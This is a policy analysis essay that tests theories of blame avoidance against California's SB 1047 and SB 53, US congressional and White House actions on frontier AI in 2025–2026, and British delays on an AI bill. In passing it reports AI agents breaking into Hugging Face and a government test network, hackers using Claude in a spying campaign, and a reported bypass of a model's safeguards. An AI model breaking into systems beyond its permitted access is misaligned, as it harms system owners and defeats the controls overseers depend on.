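They argue, in part, that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a full account of the causes. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many of them have worked for or taken money from large technology companies. A system can also run safely for years before it fails. An official who waits for proof of harm will therefore hear too little about dangers that are new, hard to measure or embarrassing to a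 company.

They also point out that industries facing rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change paid to create doubt and then said that the doubt justified waiting. To show the likeness, they print three unattributed statements with strikingly similar wording side by side: congressional testimony about tobacco from 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing an AI bill.

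That comparison proves less than it seems to, because someone with honest doubts about a weak warning would use the same words. The warnings in all four historical examples also turned out to be right. Including the swine flu programme of 1976, which responded to a warning that turned out to be wrong, would make the list less one-sided.

The opposing side also has a reasonable case. Early rules may fail or burden the wrong companies, and legislators seldom repeal them quickly. Bommasani and colleagues give an example of how quickly circumstances can change. Some proposals in 2024 identified dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. Within months DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed that a developer could reach a given level of performance with less computing power. Others on this side want officials to consider only marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already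 do with tools such as search engines.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems (such as a ban on releasing certain models), from process regulation, which governs how they go about it (such as requirements to register a model, assess its risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers). They argue that weak evidence can be a reason to delay a ban, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce evidence. They list fifteen such measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place, and Britain and the United States had one each, a national AI institute.

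I found no cost measurements to support the claim that the burden of registration is practically negligible. Some of the fifteen measures also do more than gather information.

One proposal would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, so a company that opposes it may be more worried about lawsuits than about paperwork. Casper and colleagues reply that if such information leads to stricter rules later, it will do so by persuading people. They add that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily.

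The two camps agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues criticise at length a 2024 article calling for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy, but that article also favoured a registry and incident reporting. It did not specify what regulators should do about either. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether the law should force companies to produce evidence now.

If someone opposes an AI rule on the grounds that the evidence is weak, a practical test is to ask whether they would support a law requiring companies to supply better evidence. A refusal suggests that the lack of evidence is not their main objection. A legislator might refuse for fear of what the evidence would oblige them to do, or because they dislike regulation of any kind.

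### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047 is a good case for trying these tests. The legislature passed the bill, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several of California's members of Congress, who wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

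Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky, and said California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. At the same time, he asked three experts for advice on AI safeguards: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

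This looked like delay by commission. The governor had stopped a bill that had visible opponents, and he could tell its supporters that experts were working on the problem. Critics also had reason to expect the report to favour waiting, because Li and several others who worked on it had signed the 2024 article on evidence-based policy.

The experts published a draft in March 2025 and the final report that June. They took no position on any bill, but they rejected the idea that policymakers should wait for observed harm. They wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict extensive damage. They counted modelling, simulations and comparisons with other industries as evidence, and said that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the March draft. They recommended that companies disclose more about their models, that outsiders check the companies' claims,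 and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of harm.

Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January. He expanded it that summer, drawing on the report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| Provision | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Yes | Yes, for large developers |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm | Yes | No |
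| Yearly outside audits | Yes, from 2026 | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

**Timing.** The date of Newsom's veto is weak evidence of his motive. He vetoed the bill five weeks before an election, but California's constitution required him to decide by the next day, and he was not on the ballot. He could not seek a third term as governor, though many people expected him to run for president.

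**Public and private statements.** In his veto message, Newsom accepted that California might have to act without Congress and should not wait for a catastrophe, so private advice calling the risk serious would not have contradicted it. Comparing the message with the advice he received would require his advisers' memos.

**Delegation.** The experts Newsom consulted had no power to make rules, which fits blame avoidance. But he never suggested that the decision was theirs, and he made it himself when a new bill arrived. If he had been using them to keep AI off the agenda, he would have discouraged Wiener from trying again, or given the experts a deadline too late for the next legislative session. But their draft appeared early enough for legislators to use.

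A general belief in light regulation does not explain Newsom's veto well, because he had signed 17 other AI bills in the month before it. He also did not say that regulating AI was outside his jurisdiction. Uncertainty is a better explanation, since he had said that evidence was missing and the companies supplied some of it in their 2025 warnings. However, stronger evidence of danger would normally make a politician more willing to accept strict rules, and the law he later signed was weaker than the bill he had vetoed.

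Lobbying could explain why the governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. SB 53 dropped the ban, the audits and the shutdown requirement, and Anthropic publicly supported it. The distinction that Casper and colleagues draw between process rules and substantive limits could also explain the two decisions. SB 1047 combined process rules with a substantive limit on releasing models, and a California governor cannot sign only part of an ordinary bill. SB 53 kept mainly the process rules, which they think a government should adopt when evidence is weak. The experts had also emphasised disclosure, so a governor who simply followed their advice might have signed much the same law.

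The case for blame avoidance is therefore fairly weak, though Newsom's signing the eventual law does not rule it out. He could have vetoed the first bill because he feared that companies would blame him for driving them out of the state, and signed the second because their opposition had softened. A researcher could check whether his office asked for changes in response to the experts' findings or to the companies' objections.

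At the end of 2024, a researcher counting delays could reasonably have counted the expert group as one, but would have had to correct that entry by autumn 2025. The delay still had consequences. Most of SB 1047's duties would have begun in January 2025, a year before those in SB 53, and California's law does not include the outside audits that SB 1047 would have required from 2026.

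## The United States government and frontier AI risk signals

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety, more than a year after California enacted SB 53. The executive branch had done more, and one of its decisions took two leading models off the market for almost three weeks.

The American separation of powers should make both agenda limitation and buck-passing attractive to elected officials. The table lists the main decisions and a warning that came before each, though the warning did not necessarily prompt the decision.

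| Date | Decision | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate removes a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill | Anthropic adds safeguards to Claude Opus 4 (May) |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump orders legal challenges to state AI laws | Anthropic reports that hackers used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign (November) |
| June 2026 | Trump issues an order on early government access to new models, and officials restrict two Anthropic models | Two models complete a simulated cyber-attack (spring) |
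| 14–16 September 2026 | Trump calls fears about AI a hoax, and a House committee chair will not commit to a vote | AI companies disclose break-ins by their agents (from July) |
| 29 September 2026 | Senator Ted Cruz blocks a safety bill, and six companies sign a voluntary accord | OpenAI halts the rollout of a new model over safety concerns (28 September) |
| Early November 2026 | The administration refuses to release information on its testing framework | The summer's break-ins |
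| 16 November 2026 | California sues OpenAI | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (July) |
| 3 December 2026 | The White House announces deadlines for the accord | Two OpenAI models break into the hardest simulated network of Britain's AI Security Institute (reported 1 December) |

### Keeping AI bills from a vote

By mid-September 2026, some lawmakers were openly pressing congressional leaders to hold votes on AI. Some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pushing for a Senate vote on their bill. The bill would have the Energy Department test advanced models for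 dangers such as loss of control.

The broadest House proposal was the FRONTIER Act. Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on 23 July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers.

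On 16 September Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would not say when his committee would vote on the bill, and said the vote might not happen until 2027. His reason was that "a bill of that magnitude needs work", according to Politico's account of the interview, which Mark (2026) reposted in *No AI regulation until next year*. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, later wrote that Guthrie announced in September that the bill would no longer advance, which goes further than the words Politico quoted.

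A committee chair who doesn't schedule a vote is using the simplest form of agenda limitation. Members who voted no would have had to explain themselves to voters who wanted AI rules, and Republicans who voted yes would have defied a president who opposed those rules. Without a vote, members faced neither problem before the election.

But Guthrie's reason was plausible. The bill was eight weeks old, and some Democrats and safety advocates disliked its proposed three-year ban on states regulating AI development. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers divided even within their own parties. Guthrie was also only one of several obstacles. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September.

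That week, the House was preparing to vote on protecting residents from the costs of data centres, while nobody expected a vote on AI safety soon, according to St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*. Weaver's theory predicts this difference. Voters in many districts were already angry about data centres, so members could join the popular side at little risk. But a bill about electricity costs is also easier to write than one about catastrophic risk, so the difference suggests blame avoidance but doesn't establish it as Guthrie's motive.

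### Senator Cruz's objection

On 29 September the Democratic senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), developers would also have had to do three things:

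- give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release
- put safety plans in place
- report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

Cruz argued that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of state laws, and he described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He said Congress should not legislate hastily or "in a closed manner".

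Cruz's objection kept the bill from a vote, but it is a poor example of a politician protecting himself from blame. He blocked a popular kind of bill under his own name and gave his reasons on the Senate floor. He had won re-election in 2024 and would not face voters again until 2030. If anyone escaped blame, it was the Republican senators on the ballot five weeks later, who never had to vote on the bill. There is no public evidence that Cruz acted for their sake, and a committee chair is the obvious person to object when someone tries to bypass the committee.

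Cruz's policy reasons are the best alternative explanation, though some apply to the bill better than others. The worry about an overpowerful board was specific to Warner's design. Competition with China is a weak argument against the bill's security controls, because they would make it harder for Chinese spies to steal models. Cruz also said that he was writing his own bill on catastrophic AI risk with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. If he simply preferred a different design, he will probably produce that bill eventually.

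Warner's request deserves the same scrutiny. He told the Senate that he hadn't talked to a member of either party who doubted the need to act, but he could have guessed that someone would object to a new regulator the Senate had not debated. In Groseclose and McCarty's model, politicians sometimes propose a measure because they expect the other side to block it and look bad. Warner's seat was up for election that November. He may also have thought that the summer's break-ins left no time for the usual procedure. Afterwards he promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*) and said he expected Congress to be away until after the election.

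Congress also passed up an obvious way to avoid blame. Trump had called for no new restrictions, so members could have voted for a popular safety bill and relied on him to veto it, as Weaver saw members do with tariffs. Voters would have blamed the president, and the companies would have faced no new rules. Party loyalty is the most likely reason members did not do this. Republicans controlled both chambers, and forcing their own president to issue an unpopular veto just before an election would have hurt him and probably them too.

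### The attempts to bar state laws

Republican leaders also tried to stop the states from legislating. In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the ban and would have opposed the bill if she had.

The single vote protected members much as the one on Reagan's 1981 budget had. In the Senate, however, opponents forced a separate vote on the ban and won 99 to 1. The result shows how much a recorded vote on a single question can matter, though some senators may have changed sides only because the ban was clearly going to lose.

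Supporters tried again that autumn and failed. In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The official reason was that companies could not compete with China while following fifty sets of rules. The FRONTIER Act's three-year bar is narrower than the original ban and would replace state requirements with federal ones.

Barring state AI laws makes little sense as blame avoidance by federal politicians, although it resembles agenda limitation because it limits what state legislatures can vote on. Several states were willing to regulate AI. California had SB 53, and in July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI models, according to *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026). A member of Congress who was worried about blame could have left AI regulation to the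 states. If Congress had barred state rules without passing its own and a disaster had followed, the members who supported the bar would have been easy to blame.

A belief in light or uniform regulation explains these attempts better, and so does lobbying by companies that wanted one set of rules. The two explanations are hard to separate because the companies, Cruz and the White House all made the same argument about a patchwork of state laws.

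### Trump's "hoax" remark

By the second week of September, AI executives were publicly warning about their own technology. The Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) contrasted their urgency with Washington's inaction. Trump dismissed the fears as a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

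Trump's "hoax" remark is a presentational strategy in Hood's scheme. It is an outright denial, which Hood and his colleagues expected to be officeholders' first response. It was a poor way to limit the agenda, because the president's posts made AI a bigger story. The remark also divided Trump's own party, as Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, publicly rejected the word.

Trump may have sincerely favoured light regulation. He had opposed restrictions on American AI companies before the September warnings, and he stated his view openly even though it was unpopular. His claim to have ample power also fits blame avoidance badly, because it would make it hard for him to say later that he could not control the companies.

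Trump's next statements are more ambiguous. Around the election in early November, he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". The two statements are compatible if he meant light guardrails. They could also reflect an officeholder who follows public opinion, softening his position before an election and hardening it again afterwards, but two remarks are too few to establish that pattern.

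The Information reported in November that administration officials were also refusing to release information about the framework under which the government tests new models. If outsiders don't know what the government tested or what it found, they cannot easily show that it ignored a bad result. There are also ordinary reasons for secrecy, since details of the tests could help hackers or reveal trade secrets. Those reasons are strongest for test results and methods, and would be much weaker for basic facts about the framework, such as which official decides what happens when a model fails.

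### Leaving safety to the companies

On 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump met AI executives at the White House and signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. The accord's official title refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

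The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent outside auditor check whether they work, and form a board committee at each company to review the auditors' reports. The text makes "every company" responsible for safe development, but also says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies would be "policing each other". When a reporter asked why anyone should trust them to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Two weeks earlier,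 Johnson had also said that the companies could self-regulate and did not need the government to tell them to slow down.

The accord resembles buck-passing, except that officials gave up no decision of their own. American companies already decided when a model was safe to release, and the accord made that arrangement official. The political effect could still be similar. In the Zurich laboratory game, people punished whoever made the final choice, and in an AI disaster the company would have made it.

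The auditors' role resembles that of the inspection agency in the worked example, which made the governor less likely to act. They would assess a company's controls and report to its board, but the accord gives them no power to stop a release. After a disaster, officials could point out that a professional auditor had approved the safeguards.

Several facts count against this reading. Trump signed the accord himself, announced it to reporters and promised to appoint someone to oversee it, which a president who wanted distance from AI safety would not have done. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Trump appointed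 its leaders and can dismiss them, so they shield him less from blame than an independent regulator would. His conduct looks at least as much like credit claiming as blame avoidance.

A preference for light regulation is again a strong alternative explanation. On the morning of the signing, Trump promised never to stifle a technology he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* interprets the accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation, and Trump described it the same way.

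Months earlier, Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute had defended this approach on its merits in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). He argued that regulators cannot foresee how people will use a new technology, and that strict rules in the 1990s would have smothered much of the internet economy. He also pointed out that most frontier companies already voluntarily let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before launch. His argument is weakest where the harm could be sudden and severe, because a government can correct a bad rule on online shopping more easily than it can undo a successful attack on a power grid.

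Critics of the accord doubted its promises would change much. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. The Democratic senator Brian Schatz asked whether companies approaching enormous stock market listings would put safety ahead of their share price.

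Voluntary promises are sometimes followed by binding rules. In July 2023 seven AI companies made safety promises to President Biden, and three months later he signed an order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. The 2026 accord could also be a first step toward binding rules. It will look like a trial run if the White House supports a law that makes audits compulsory, but more like a way of keeping the decision away from the government if officials cite the accord as the reason to reject such a law.

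### Whom officials have blamed

Officials have used scapegoating less than the other strategies, at least in their reported statements. The theory predicts this, because scapegoating usually follows a disaster, and no attack by an AI system has yet caused the kind of public catastrophe that ends careers.

The accord made the companies responsible for safety in advance, but Trump has mostly praised them. That could make it harder for him to blame them later, because opponents would replay his remark about "outstanding people".

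Trump and Johnson both tried to discredit warnings about AI. Trump called the issue a "sick conspiracy", implying that somebody was behind it. Johnson was milder and said that the industry's concerns about AI wiping out humanity were overstated. This was not scapegoating, because neither man was blaming anyone for a harm he himself had helped to cause.

Trump, Johnson and Cruz all cited competition with China as a reason not to restrict American companies. None of them blamed China for the summer's break-ins. The week before the accord, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. But Trump told reporters he had been reluctant to cooperate because the United States was ahead.

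The Trump administration has blamed former President Biden for regulating AI too much. A January 2025 White House fact sheet described his executive order on AI as needlessly burdensome to companies. That criticism would do little to deflect blame after an AI disaster, since voters would be asking why the government had not done more.

The Democratic senator Ruben Gallego complained that the Senate and House "cannot match the speed" of AI, and Chris Van Hollen, another Democrat, compared the Senate to a glacier. Blaming the Senate's procedures shifts responsibility away from individual senators, but the complaint was largely accurate, since both men were in the minority and had no control over the timetable. Gallego also proposed a remedy, a select committee on AI with the power to subpoena company executives.

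### The stalled Senate talks

In September, the bill that Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz were negotiating was the Senate's most likely route to an AI law that year. On 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators disagreed on how far it should go. Four days later, Thune called it the "right approach" but was unsure it would gain any traction. John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, saw nothing close to a vote and blamed a crowded timetable. Several Republican senators said their weekly policy lunch that day included no in-depth discussion of AI regulation.

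By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that he was frustrated and that his committee could not take up the bill until after the election unless the parties agreed. Speaking about the House the same day, Johnson promised that lawmakers would continue to "assess and further deliberate".

The timing is consistent with delay for electoral reasons. Senators avoided a divisive vote, and candidates could tell voters that work was continuing, much as candidates in 1982 could point to the Social Security commission. But Congress normally leaves Washington in October of an election year, and the senators also had real disagreements. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard, while Cruz insisted that any federal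 standard deal with state laws. Both held these positions before the September warnings.

Events after the election weaken the idea that senators were only waiting for it to be over. If the election had been the main obstacle, the talks should have sped up afterward. In November, Obernolte and Trahan released a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, which would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and make the largest developers submit to outside evaluation. Three other House members published a rival outline. But as of late November, no frontier AI bill had reached a floor vote in either chamber.

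By then, according to Faisal's summary of a *New York Times* report, Democrats were set to take control of both chambers in January, with committee chairs who favoured stronger oversight. A Democrat who expected to write the bill in January had a new reason to wait rather than settle for a compromise in December. Republicans had the opposite incentive, so anyone who had put off the bill in the hope of weaker rules may have miscalculated.

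Rivalry between committees also slowed Congress. Several committees share authority over AI, and according to Faisal, their leaders compete for credit and control, which stalls bills before they get a hearing. He describes this as the main obstacle, though he also mentions unresolved disputes over compulsory testing and state laws.

Committee rivalry is evidence against blame avoidance. Several committees in Congress wanted to decide on AI, whereas the Swiss federal government and the cantons each wanted the other to decide when they disagreed over closing restaurants. A chair who saw AI as a source of blame would have been happy to let another committee handle it. The rivalry makes more sense if the chairs expected credit for writing the country's first frontier AI law, or wanted the influence and campaign donations that come with authority over a rich industry. Those motives are almost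 the opposite of blame avoidance, though the rivalry still causes delay.

### Restricting two Anthropic models

The decisions of June 2026 fit the usual picture of blame avoidance least well. The administration began the year with a light approach, and in the spring it published an industry-friendly proposal for a national framework. Models that could find and exploit software flaws then alarmed some officials. Londono wrote in late May that the administration was divided and that some officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", meaning a company would need approval before selling a model.

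In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement, as Lawfare recounted in October.

Early that month Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a more restricted consumer version, Fable 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls, the laws that limit what foreigners can obtain from American companies, to both models. According to Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals immediately. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. They returned on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

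The losers were easy to identify, since a major company lost sales of its newest products for 19 days and its customers lost tools they had started to use. No AI disaster had frightened the public into demanding such a step. An officeholder who wanted only to avoid complaints would therefore have done nothing.

Fear of blame could still have contributed. Anonymous officials suggested that Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Once the government knew of such a flaw, its failure to act would have been very hard to excuse if someone used the model in a serious attack. In the worked example, publishing the engineers' findings increased the blame the governor would face for ignoring them, which made the governor more willing to act. A private report from Amazon could have had the same effect if officials expected it to become public eventually.

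The lack of an explanation is harder to interpret. More than a month after the order, Bailey wrote that the government had given no official notice of what triggered the restrictions or why it lifted them. Officials who wanted credit for protecting the public would have described the danger. In Fishman and Klunover's model, however, an incumbent who acts suffers only if voters learn that the danger was never real, and keeping the evidence secret makes that less likely. Bailey points to evidence that the danger was not real, since the same weakness existed in less powerful models on sale since October 2025. If he is right, officials either misjudged the danger or worried about what a more capable model could do with the same flaw.

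At least three explanations do not involve blame. The first is national security, since officials may have had classified information about foreign hackers. The second is limited legal authority. Export-control law gives the government power over foreign access but much less over sales to Americans, which may be why it issued an awkward order instead of suspending the release. The third is hostility to Anthropic. The Next Web has reported that the company was in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on the military use of its models. But hostility to Anthropic would not explain why the government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

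Bailey thinks the government was improvising, with no agreed way of measuring the risk and too few experts. Lawfare argued that the order and the restrictions together amounted to a licensing system in practice. Such a system could make blame easier to avoid. If a model causes harm, officials can say that the framework was voluntary and the company chose to release it, and if the government holds a model back, they can say that the company agreed. Nobody has shown that this was the purpose, and a government with no clear statute to rely on might have ended up with the same arrangement by accident.

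### The December deadlines

The September accord set no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and the White House published the schedule below, as given in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
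| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping its promises |

Officials who want to avoid blame usually prefer vague promises, because nobody can say when a company has broken one. With these dates, a reporter can check on 1 January whether each company has hired an auditor. If one has not, people will ask what the White House intends to do. The administration therefore took on some avoidable risk of embarrassment.

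The risk is small. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract, and the last item commits it only to aim for a meeting. The schedule requires the companies to set up a system for checking safety but includes no standard for how safe a model has to be.

The AI Security Institute had published its alarming results two days earlier, but the meeting and the schedule were probably already in preparation, so the results are unlikely to have prompted them. The coming change of control in Congress may have mattered more. The White House opposed binding rules, so it had good reason to show before January that the voluntary system was working. Officials may also have wanted the audits for their own sake, and setting dates is the obvious next step after signing an agreement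 that has none.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI is based in San Francisco and is one of the state's best-known employers.

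A lawsuit that puts all the blame on OpenAI could be seen as slight scapegoating, because it draws attention away from Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a bill that would have put stricter duties on companies such as OpenAI. But California's attorney general, who normally brings such cases, is elected separately from the governor and had no part in the veto. The accusation is also plausible because OpenAI ran the test.

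Credit claiming is a more convincing political motive, because suing a powerful company over a notorious incident is likely to be popular. But the state filed the case nearly two weeks after the election, too late to win anyone votes that year. The simplest explanation is that officials thought OpenAI had broken the law and took about four months to prepare a complaint.

A lawsuit comes after the harm, so it cannot replace a precaution, though the prospect of damages may make other companies more careful. A judge would also decide the case, so California cannot easily control what happens next, and losing would be embarrassing. If the case survives OpenAI's early objections, the state will be able to demand internal documents about what the company knew before July. These may also show what the company had told government officials, and when.

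## Britain, the European Union and frontier AI risk signals

A British government with a large majority can pass almost any law it wants, so it would probably find it harder than Congress does to leave a decision to somebody else. Labour won such a majority in July 2024, after its manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie later urged the party to keep that promise. By early December 2026, the government had not published a frontier AI bill.

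### The British bill that never appeared

Two weeks after the election, the government set out its plans for the coming parliamentary session in the King's Speech. It said it would seek suitable legislation for developers of the most powerful AI models, but the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the law would come within a year. He planned to turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and to make the government's testing body, now the AI Security Institute, independent of ministers.

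Ministers then repeatedly delayed the bill. The table lists the reasons the *Guardian* reported in 2025 and those that ministers gave in public in 2026.

| Date | Reason for not legislating yet |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Britain should stay in step with the new Trump administration and remain attractive to AI companies |
| June 2025 | The government wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright |
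| May 2026 | Existing rules already apply to AI at the point of use |
| September 2026 | Copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain |
| December 2026 | A British law could cost the country access to models built abroad |

In December 2025 Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill, according to CIPR's *December AI policy update* (2025). In May 2026 an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that regulations already covered AI at the point of use, and that a new act let the government apply its rules on illegal content to chatbots. Neither measure would let officials inspect a dangerous model before its release.

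While people still expected a bill, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, warned that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. It called existing safeguards, which relied heavily on voluntary commitments, "imperfect and fragile", according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*.

The plans for compulsory testing lapsed under Keir Starmer, whom Andy Burnham replaced as prime minister in the summer of 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had drafted them, has since closed. Closing a department makes a promise easier to drop, because the ministers who inherit its work did not make the promise. However, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had held the same brief under Starmer, so the government had not simply forgotten the plans. Burnham also gave him a seat in the cabinet, which made AI more prominent.

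Five reasons for the same result look suspicious, and Labour ministers had also kept finding grounds for one more review of the Child Support Agency. However, the reasons came from different ministers under two prime ministers, and the first and last both concern dependence on the United States. Someone whose reason was that dependence throughout could have given the other three because they were more comfortable to say in public.

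The reason Narayan gave in September for not legislating was the weakest. He said at that month's Labour Party conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, because the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and copyright law forbade training a frontier model. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer interviewed by Breese, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. Even a complete ban on training models in Britain would not protect people there from a model trained in California.

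### Reynolds's statement

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent testing of frontier models before release should not become a legal duty. He said that no single country could pass such a law on its own, and that Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He argued that frontier development was concentrated in the United States and China (Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*). He also said that making the risks disappear was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, has the fuller account).

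The government had spent the previous week warning about AI. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and might soon improve itself without human direction (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). That afternoon his office published a letter to him from the AI Security Institute. Burnham cited the institute's warning that AI could advance faster than people can control it, and told MPs that AI tools had enabled a hack of the country's benefits system (Constantin, 2026, *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*). The head of MI6, the intelligence service, then called for testing before release to become the norm.

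Taken literally, Reynolds's claim is wrong. South Korea has had a national AI law, with safety duties for the largest systems, since January 2026, and two US states, California and Illinois, have also legislated. He probably meant that one country's law could not control the danger. That is partly true, because a British law cannot stop an American company from training a model, and criminals abroad could use the model against Britain even if no one sold it there.

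Suppose the dam stood across the border in a neighbouring country. The governor could not order the water lowered, but could still build flood walls, draw up evacuation plans and refuse to buy the dam's electricity without seeing the inspection reports. A governor who said only that the neighbour had to act would be right about lowering the water but would be ignoring these other measures.

Reynolds was arguably passing the buck. When Labour promised in 2024 to regulate the leading AI developers, it knew that almost all of them were American or Chinese, so their location cannot explain why the promise became impossible to keep. The danger had also become easier to demonstrate since then.

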